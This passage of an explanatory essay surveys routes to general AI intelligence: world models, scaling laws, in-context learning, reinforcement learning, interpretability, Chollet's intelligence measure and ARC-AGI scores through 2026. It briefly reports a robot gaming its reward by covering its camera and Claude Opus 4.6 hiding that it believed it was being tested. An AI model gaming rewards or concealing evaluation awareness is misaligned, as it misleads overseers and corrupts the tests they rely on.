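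AXIOM's developers evaluated it on their own benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which allows 10,000 interactions in each of ten games. That is a tenth of what DreamerV3 had in its shortest Atari test. In every game, a few objects follow smooth paths and occasionally affect one another, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of how quickly AXIOM learns in worlds that fit those assumptions, but not of how general it is.

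### Does intelligence need a body?

Some roboticists think the search for a good internal model is a mistake. As Richens and colleagues recount, Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the table again does not need a stored picture of it. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could emerge from a constant loop of sensing and acting, with no explicit representation of the world. Later authors, such as Rolf Pfeifer, added that the body's mechanics handle some of the control. For example, a well-shaped pair of mechanical legs can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer.

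Two predictions follow from this embodiment thesis. The first is that capable agents don't need world models. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with no explicit model have learned a wide range of tasks, but their theorem suggests that such agents learn an implicit model if they can handle long sequences of goals. Brooks's view fits best where an agent only has to react to what is in front of it, and the theorem doesn't require a model for those agents either.

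The second prediction is that a machine without a body will not become generally intelligent. Language models are strong evidence against this because they learn mostly from text and now cover a wider range of tasks than any robot. A defender can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, which may well be why it is so useful. But then a machine can get much of the benefit of a body from text, without having one.

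Dreamer 4 gives a rough idea of how much first-hand experience a machine needs. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only some of those hours. With 10 hours of actions, the model achieved 53% or 75% of the improvement in prediction it gained from the full set, depending on the measure. With 100 hours, it achieved 85% or 100%. When the researchers supplied actions from only one of the game's three dimensions, the model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well, even though it had seen them only in video.

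The model learned mostly from video and needed a small amount of action data to connect what it had learned to its own controls. V-JEPA 2's use of 62 hours of robot video fits the same pattern. A narrower embodiment thesis, limited to physical skill, remains possible. Tightening a screw or folding a shirt relies on touch and force, which video doesn't record, and the internet has no million-hour archive of touch or force data.

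## General ability from large-scale learning

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from huge collections of video, much as language models learned from text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had already made a broader argument for this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately ...". He meant search and learning, which both keep improving as computers get faster.

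Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. He thinks most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be the main way to improve a program. But hand-written knowledge becomes no more useful as computation gets cheaper, and it may get in the way of a method that could use the extra power.

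Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second but scored them using thousands of features its designers chose. AlphaZero is a better example because it started with only the rules.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had moved their ingenuity into designing the networks. The convolutional networks that succeeded at vision have a human insight built in, that an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues later compared these networks with transformers, which make weaker assumptions about images, in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The convolutional networks did better when trained on about a million images, but the transformers did better with 300 million. Sutton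 would predict this result, though transformers still contain assumptions, as every learner must.

### What ten times the computation buys

Sutton did not say how much improvement to expect. Scaling laws do, by fitting an equation to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and arrived at

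L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L is the average log loss per token, here in natural logarithms. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The middle row of this table describes Chinchilla, which the team trained. The rows on either side are for a tenth and ten times as much computation, divided between size and data in the same way.

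| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Loss above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 5.9 × 10^22 | 2.04 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 0.17 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. The second increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss by less. Other researchers later refitted the same data and got somewhat different constants, so the exact figures matter less than the shape of the curve.

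A small fall in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.86, can hide large changes in ability because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's chance of getting it right rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. The last step in the table is large enough to include more than 300 improvements of this size. But the law doesn't predict which abilities will improve, and nobody has an equally reliable law for abilities.

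### Why predicting text takes knowledge of the world

Language models are first trained on a narrow task, predicting the next token. In the sentence "High tide was at noon, so by six the boats were resting on the …", grammar indicates a noun, but predicting it well also requires knowing that tides fall for about six hours and that boats in a shallow harbour then sit on mud. A model that knows these facts will have a lower loss on this sentence and on thousands of others about harbours. The training text also covers medicine, law, cookery and computer code, so training favours knowledge of those subjects too.

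The pressure to predict text need not produce real understanding, since a model might rely on word associations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to make legal moves almost always, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it was using a model of the board.

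*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) reports a less encouraging case, in which a transformer was trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The model's turns were nearly always legal, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and its routes often failed when the researchers forced detours. Training a model to predict text therefore favors an accurate model of the world only where inaccuracies would cause errors in predicting that text. Othello games reach so many different positions that shortcuts fail, but errors in much of the street map don't affect predictions of ordinary taxi rides.

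### Learning to learn

A good language model can handle a task that it meets for the first time by learning from its input. If a user invents five words, defines them and asks for a sentence that contains all five, the model will write one without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues made this ability, called in-context learning, famous with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and found that larger models gained more from examples in the input.

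In-context learning comes from the structure of the training task. Each document has its own characters, notation and habits, which a model can discover in the first pages and use to predict the later ones. Training lowers the total loss

Σ(documents) Σ(t) −ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The weights change slowly, over millions of documents. Within a single document they are fixed, and the only way to predict page ten better than page one is to learn from the pages between. The slow process thus favours weights that carry out a fast learning process, which is why researchers call it learning to learn.

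Garg and colleagues studied in-context learning in isolation in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They generated random linear functions, such as y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ but with more variables, and showed a transformer some pairs of inputs and outputs from each. After training, the network predicted the outputs of new functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for this task, although no one had programmed that method into it.

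Raventós and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment but varied the number of functions in the training data. A network trained on a small number treated every new problem as if it came from one of those functions. Once the number passed a threshold, the network could also solve problems from functions of the same type that it had never seen. The breadth of internet text may have a similar effect on language models, but natural documents are far messier than linear functions, and nobody has measured where such a threshold would lie.

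### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A model that predicts text will continue a proof as a typical author would, including the usual mistakes. Since late 2024 the leading companies have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a simple version with its model R1 in January 2025. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a score of

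Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is its mark. With 4 correct attempts out of 16, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the positive attempts more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely. On a set of American competition problems, this raised the share that the model solved at the first try from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers also grew longer, as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

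If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a starting model that succeeds occasionally. An untrained network writing random tokens would almost never prove a theorem, so this practice depends on the model's earlier training on text.

Some researchers concluded that practice adds no new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of tries at each problem and found that the original models solved at least as many problems as the ones that had practised. But a model with a 1% chance of success per try has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, so this test barely distinguishes very unreliable skills from reliable ones. In long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a proof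 takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one proof in a million, while a model that is right 99% of the time per step will complete 82%.

### Did generality arrive with language models?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford think models crossed the main threshold before this second stage existed. Their 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages that models already handled, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks outside their training. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose.

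Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he considers language special because predicting the next word takes knowledge of whatever people write about, while predicting the next move in chess only produces a chess player. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In a language model, language is not cleanly separate from abilities such as mathematics and chess, whereas in people, brain damage can take away language and leave those abilities intact. A model can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly, such as a calculator for arithmetic.

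The argument is convincing about the range of requests a model can attempt, which is close to Pei Wang's modest sense of "general", but less convincing about how well the model handles them. The models of 2023 would attempt any multiplication problem, but they got long ones wrong and people mocked them for it. ENIAC could run any program that fitted in its memory, given time and working valves, whereas more time would not have helped an early language model that had misinterpreted the question. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can fairly answer that people are also unreliable at long multiplication. How much reliability generality requires is a matter of definition, and the models have since become far more reliable.

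### Where the models stand in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In the standard form of the theory,

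expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a = 0.1. A model at 169 should score about 60% on it, and a model at 174 about 71%.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025. Progress sped up when companies added reasoning to their models in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 is above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is a single data point.

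Mathematics has changed the most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

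djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI does not rely mainly on searching for counterexamples, a narrow method that suits a fast machine with little insight. The share was similar in the collection that OpenAI released in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that one model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems from most of the broad areas of mathematics, and that 78 of these results were counterexamples. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. The model failed on more than nine problems in ten, though mathematicians had not solved those problems either.

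Machines can apparently settle famous conjectures, but mathematics is unusually easy to check, so practice with automatic marking should help most there. Evidence of breadth has to come from other work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists large software migrations, three working electronic devices designed from scratch and two open problems in the physics of black holes among the work of a single underlying model. But Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

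Ben Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This may well be right about his own use of the model, but it now looks wrong as a claim about the limits of the method, because no person had managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Goertzel could still distinguish solving a problem that someone else has posed from inventing a new field or kind of question. Counting solved problems cannot settle whether a model can do the latter, and a fair test would need some agreement on what observable behavior would show a creative spark.

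### Compared with a child

Joscha Bach objects to how much text models need. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human being and to learn better from far less text. Current models are far from this. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times the 100 million or so words that a 13-year-old has heard or read.

One reply is that children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the optic nerve than a language model reads in training. But children who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so the extra bytes can't be essential.

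Another reply is that evolution did most of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the text used to train Llama 3 comes to tens of terabytes. The genome therefore cannot hold anything close to that much information. It could encode a very good method of learning, but then Bach is right that a better method exists, and people looking for principles of intelligence want to find it.

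A more successful defence is that models need much of their training data for knowledge rather than grammar. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits entrants to the amount of language that a child encounters. Its first winners did better on the contest's tests, many of them about grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar evidently doesn't take that much text. The rest provides knowledge that 13-year-olds also lack, such as tax law, protein chemistry and the plots of obscure novels. A model trained on all this text can then learn a new task from a few examples in its input.

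Bach's objection still holds where data is scarce. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 12 times as much text, according to the equation from Hoffmann and colleagues. Nobody can collect 12 times as much evidence about a rare disease or a newly built factory, and a machine that needs that much is less general than one that can learn from less.

### Learning that stops after training

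A person becomes much more useful over a year of working in an office. A language model starts every conversation with the same weights, and whatever it learned in the last one is lost unless the software around it kept a record. This limitation nearly disqualifies language models under Wang's definition of intelligence, which requires adaptation in real time.

Developers fix a network's weights partly because further training can destroy what it has learned. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill while learning the second, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which works but requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again.

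Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of picture. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Occasionally resetting a few of the least-used units to random values prevented the decline. The defect therefore lies in the standard training method, not in neural networks themselves, though a fix that works on small image networks may not work on the largest language models.

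Companies work around the problem by giving models long inputs and files of notes, and by regularly replacing them with newer versions. This is often enough for facts, because looking up a client's preferences works as well as remembering them. Skills are harder to supply this way. Someone who reads thorough notes on playing the violin still can't play it, and a model that needs thousands of attempts to master an unfamiliar tool can't fit them all into its input. How far notes can replace changes to the weights is an open question, though they may be able to replace many of them for office work.

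### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people who count language models as the best confirmation of *The Bitter Lesson*. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the models depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, as well as on computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as vision systems that learned their features overtook those with hand-written ones.

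He also holds that a language model predicts what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent predicts what will happen and can learn from the outcome when it is wrong. In his view, a model talking to a user gets no such correction because it has no goal that would make one reply better than another. This criticism fits a model trained only on text well. But a model that is also trained on writing code that must pass tests has both a goal and a source of correction, even if the goal lasts only as long as the exercise.

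David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to operate in one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of the short, separate conversations of 2025 models, and to act through the same digital and physical tools that people use. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results for an agent that teaches Spanish or heart rate and sleep for one that coaches fitness, rather than from people's opinions of the agent's answers. The agents could also reason in ways that do not resemble human thought.

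An agent rewarded on a single measurement could exploit it, as the cleaning robot did by covering its camera. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second network that combines many measurements into a reward and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy with the results. The user still has to notice the problem, which may take a while with an agent that works over years.

Silver and Sutton argued mainly that imitation will reach a limit because human data cannot contain discoveries that people have yet to make. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs in formal language and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The mathematical results of 2026 partly support them. Companies got these results by adding practice to imitation, as Silver and Sutton recommended, but the practice built on human text instead of replacing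 it, and the models had no years-long stream of experience. Sutton's stronger prediction, that agents will do better without the human starting point, came true in Go. The Go board is small enough that random play can finish a game and produce a winner, but there is no equivalent for running a hospital.

### A principle, or a machine that contains one

*The Bitter Lesson* recommends which methods researchers should pursue but does not explain what intelligence consists of. Sutton would not see that as a gap, because he thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that people should build only the methods that can discover this complexity.

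The training rule, adjusting the weights to lower the prediction loss, has a good claim to be a principle. It is not specific to any domain, can be stated exactly in a few lines of mathematics, and runs on computers every day. It is also a form of compression. But it produces nothing of general use when applied to a small network or to data with little variety, and researchers had it for decades before it produced a broadly capable machine. Any explanation of that machine's broad ability has to include the size of the network, the variety of the text and the practice that follows the initial training. No theory yet combines these to predict which abilities will appear.

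The principle might instead be inside the trained network. Training on linear functions produced a method much like least squares, a short, general rule for such problems. Training on text from across the internet might have produced a broader rule for learning from examples. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal computations to find out.

In small networks this has worked. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that had learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turned each number into an angle and used the identity

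cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

to add the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Its training data contained no trigonometry. The researchers confirmed the account by removing the relevant components, after which the network could no longer do the sums.

Large models have been hard to explain completely, and two of the best-equipped groups in the field have now put that goal aside. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by splitting them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety research that can be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as its members wrote in *A Pragmatic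 Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams also had practical reasons, since companies urgently need ways to catch misbehaviour in models they already use.

Researchers have made more progress on a less ambitious kind of understanding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. The team used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a description can show what a model is representing at a given moment, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to learn.

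Reading the model's written reasoning is no substitute either, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than its predecessors.

Engineers have often been ahead of the theory. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits the efficiency of any heat engine. Theory may similarly catch up with language models. If there is a general learning rule in their weights, researchers could one day write it as a short program and run it without the billions of parameters. There may also be no such rule, and the models' breadth may come from a vast number of special methods that work well together.

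## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills

A language model gets the same score for solving a hard problem whether it worked out a method itself or was trained on thousands of similar problems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought such scores had misled the field for decades. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at one task with enough data or built-in knowledge, but that the resulting system may be no better at learning anything else.

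Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also serve other purposes. Deep Blue's designers supplied much of its chess knowledge, so its victories are better evidence of their intelligence than of the machine's. Sceptics tend to answer each new success by denying that the machine is really thinking, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet thinks this accusation confuses a process with its product, because engineers can use their intelligence to make a chess program that isn't itself intelligent.

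He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as

I = Avg(T) [ωθ Σ(C) p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The average covers the tasks T in some chosen range. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is how much the evaluator values that skill. C is a course of training that brings the system to θ, and p(C) is its probability, so a system that reaches θ only half the time scores half as much.

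The fraction compares what the system had to work out with what it received. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let K(S | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of x. Then

P = [K(S) − K(S | system)] / K(S) and GD = K(S | system, R) / K(S),

where "system" means the system before training and R is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. P, the prior knowledge, is the share of the solution that the system already contains. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when the system's starting knowledge and R are combined. E, the experience, is the new and relevant information in the training data, added up over every step and also divided by K(S).

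Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long. Suppose also that two learners reach that standard every time, and that ωθ is 1.

| | Newcomer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge at the start | 100 bits (P = 0.1) | 600 bits (P = 0.6) |
| Relevant information from practice | 500 bits (E = 0.5) | 300 bits (E = 0.3) |
| Still missing after both | 400 bits (GD = 0.4) | 100 bits (GD = 0.1) |
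| GD / (P + E) | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The newcomer scores six times as high as the specialist, even though they play equally well and the specialist needed less practice. Built-in knowledge lowers the specialist's score in two ways, because it raises P and leaves the specialist less to work out. Slow learning also lowers the score. If the newcomer had needed to see the same information three times, E would be 1.5 and its score would fall to 0.25.

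Chollet's concept of generalisation difficulty conflicts with the view that the shortest explanation is best. In his example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule, "true if x is above 0", fits both. The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that a compressor would discard. This can happen, but if −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right, so the example doesn't establish which preference is usually better.

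### What nobody can compute

Nobody can compute P, E or GD. All three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate, and on S, the ideal solution, which researchers would first have to find. For a language model, calculating P would mean working out how much of the solution to an unfamiliar puzzle its weights already contain. The evaluator chooses θ and ω. Researchers can measure only the system's final skill and, with enough repeated training runs, its chance of reaching θ.

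Chollet concedes that it would be "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He instead advises comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, giving them the same small amount of experience, and counting how many new tasks they solve. He also recommends using only tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, and a test built on that idea ranked people no higher than Q-learning. Chollet's approach avoids this problem by using human abilities as the standard.

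Chollet's formula ignores how much computing power a system uses, although he suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. He does not present it as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. That is enough to justify a benchmark of efficient learning, provided that people do not treat its score as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

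### Puzzles that need no schooling

To hold prior knowledge constant, Chollet used Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It holds that people are born with a few basic assumptions, which they share with many other animals. People assume that objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact, and that some objects are agents that pursue goals. People can also compare and add small numbers, and have a sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, assumes these ideas and avoids learned ones, such as words and arrows.

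The table shows a one-row version of one of his puzzles, with R for red, B for blue and a dot for an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R . . . B | . . . R R B |
| Example 2 | . B . . R . | . B R . . . |
| Test | R . . B . . | ? |

The rule "move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves two cells to the left. "Red slides towards blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer is ". . R B . .". This rule is simple only for a solver that already has the ideas of an object, movement and contact.

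ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and each puzzle includes about three examples. The solver has to produce the whole output grid without a mistake, and Chollet originally allowed three tries. He made most of the puzzles by hand because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 were for training and 400 for public evaluation, and he kept the other 200 secret.

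At first, there was little evidence that people could solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and Chollet left a proper study for later. ARC Prize, the foundation that he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmarks, gathered stronger evidence for ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format but require several steps of reasoning. More than 400 untrained people tried them, taking about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

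ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, according to arahim3's *Navigating ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to a company's servers, at a small risk of a leak. It reserves the fully private set for a competition in which programs run without internet access.

A brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. Language models did worse for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The test used 100 hidden puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024), so o3 could not simply have memorised the answers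 to public ones.

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for longer. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system by the company Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, scored 54% at $30 per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

In the first two versions, the solver receives all the evidence at once. Chollet had called this a weakness in 2019 and suggested letting the solver ask for new examples, with a score based on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, develops this idea with simple video games. As ARC Prize describes them in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the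 goal. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. Its developers considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This test applies the idea that compression reveals shared structure.

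ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered including it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs when it meets a game for the first time. For each level it is

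(h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. ARC Prize caps the result slightly above 1, so that an agent that stumbles on a shortcut cannot inflate its total. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%, and one that takes twice as many as people earns 25%. Thinking and using tools cost nothing, because only moves in the game count.

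Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and gets no further. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. ARC Prize stops a model on any level where it has used five times the human number of actions, so a finished level scores at least about 4%. A total below 1% therefore means the model finished very few levels beyond the easy introductory ones.

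This score is much closer to Chollet's formula than a percentage of correct answers is, because it measures how much experience an agent needs. But it leaves out prior knowledge, and commercial models have a large, unknown amount of it.

### The scores of 2026

The best entry in a 2025 trial competition, a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. General-purpose models at first did much worse on the full benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon raised it to 30.2%.

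Meanwhile, other researchers got far higher scores on the public games by changing the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves, and the model solved three public games about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize then tried this harness on games the team had not seen. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1%, but in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, but that a harness designed around a few games would not reliably help with others.

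Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model first decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35%, compared with 13.33% for the same model in the official setup.

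Such a large difference is good evidence that a model can play much better when it has to state and test its beliefs about a game. However, the scores are probably too high. If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, although the benchmark is supposed to measure a first encounter. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and anyone who designs a harness can study them. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

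In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the hidden games without a harness built for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the "standard" harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

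Astra also turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking and planning. Schema had imposed a similar method from outside. In both cases, efficient play came with a short, testable model of the world, as one would expect if compression and world models matter for intelligence. To show that the rules caused the efficiency, researchers would have to stop the same model from writing rules and compare the results.

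The table shows scores on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The November figures with preserved reasoning come from ARC Prize's list of results, and Faisal reports the standard scores for the models released since October.

| Release or report in 2026 | Model | Official or standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
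| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Entrants had to publish their code and run their programs offline, so the programs could not use the strongest commercial models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Three other teams also passed the required 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody qualified for that contest's $700,000 grand prize.

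By then the commercial models were ahead on both tests, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The dispute over memory

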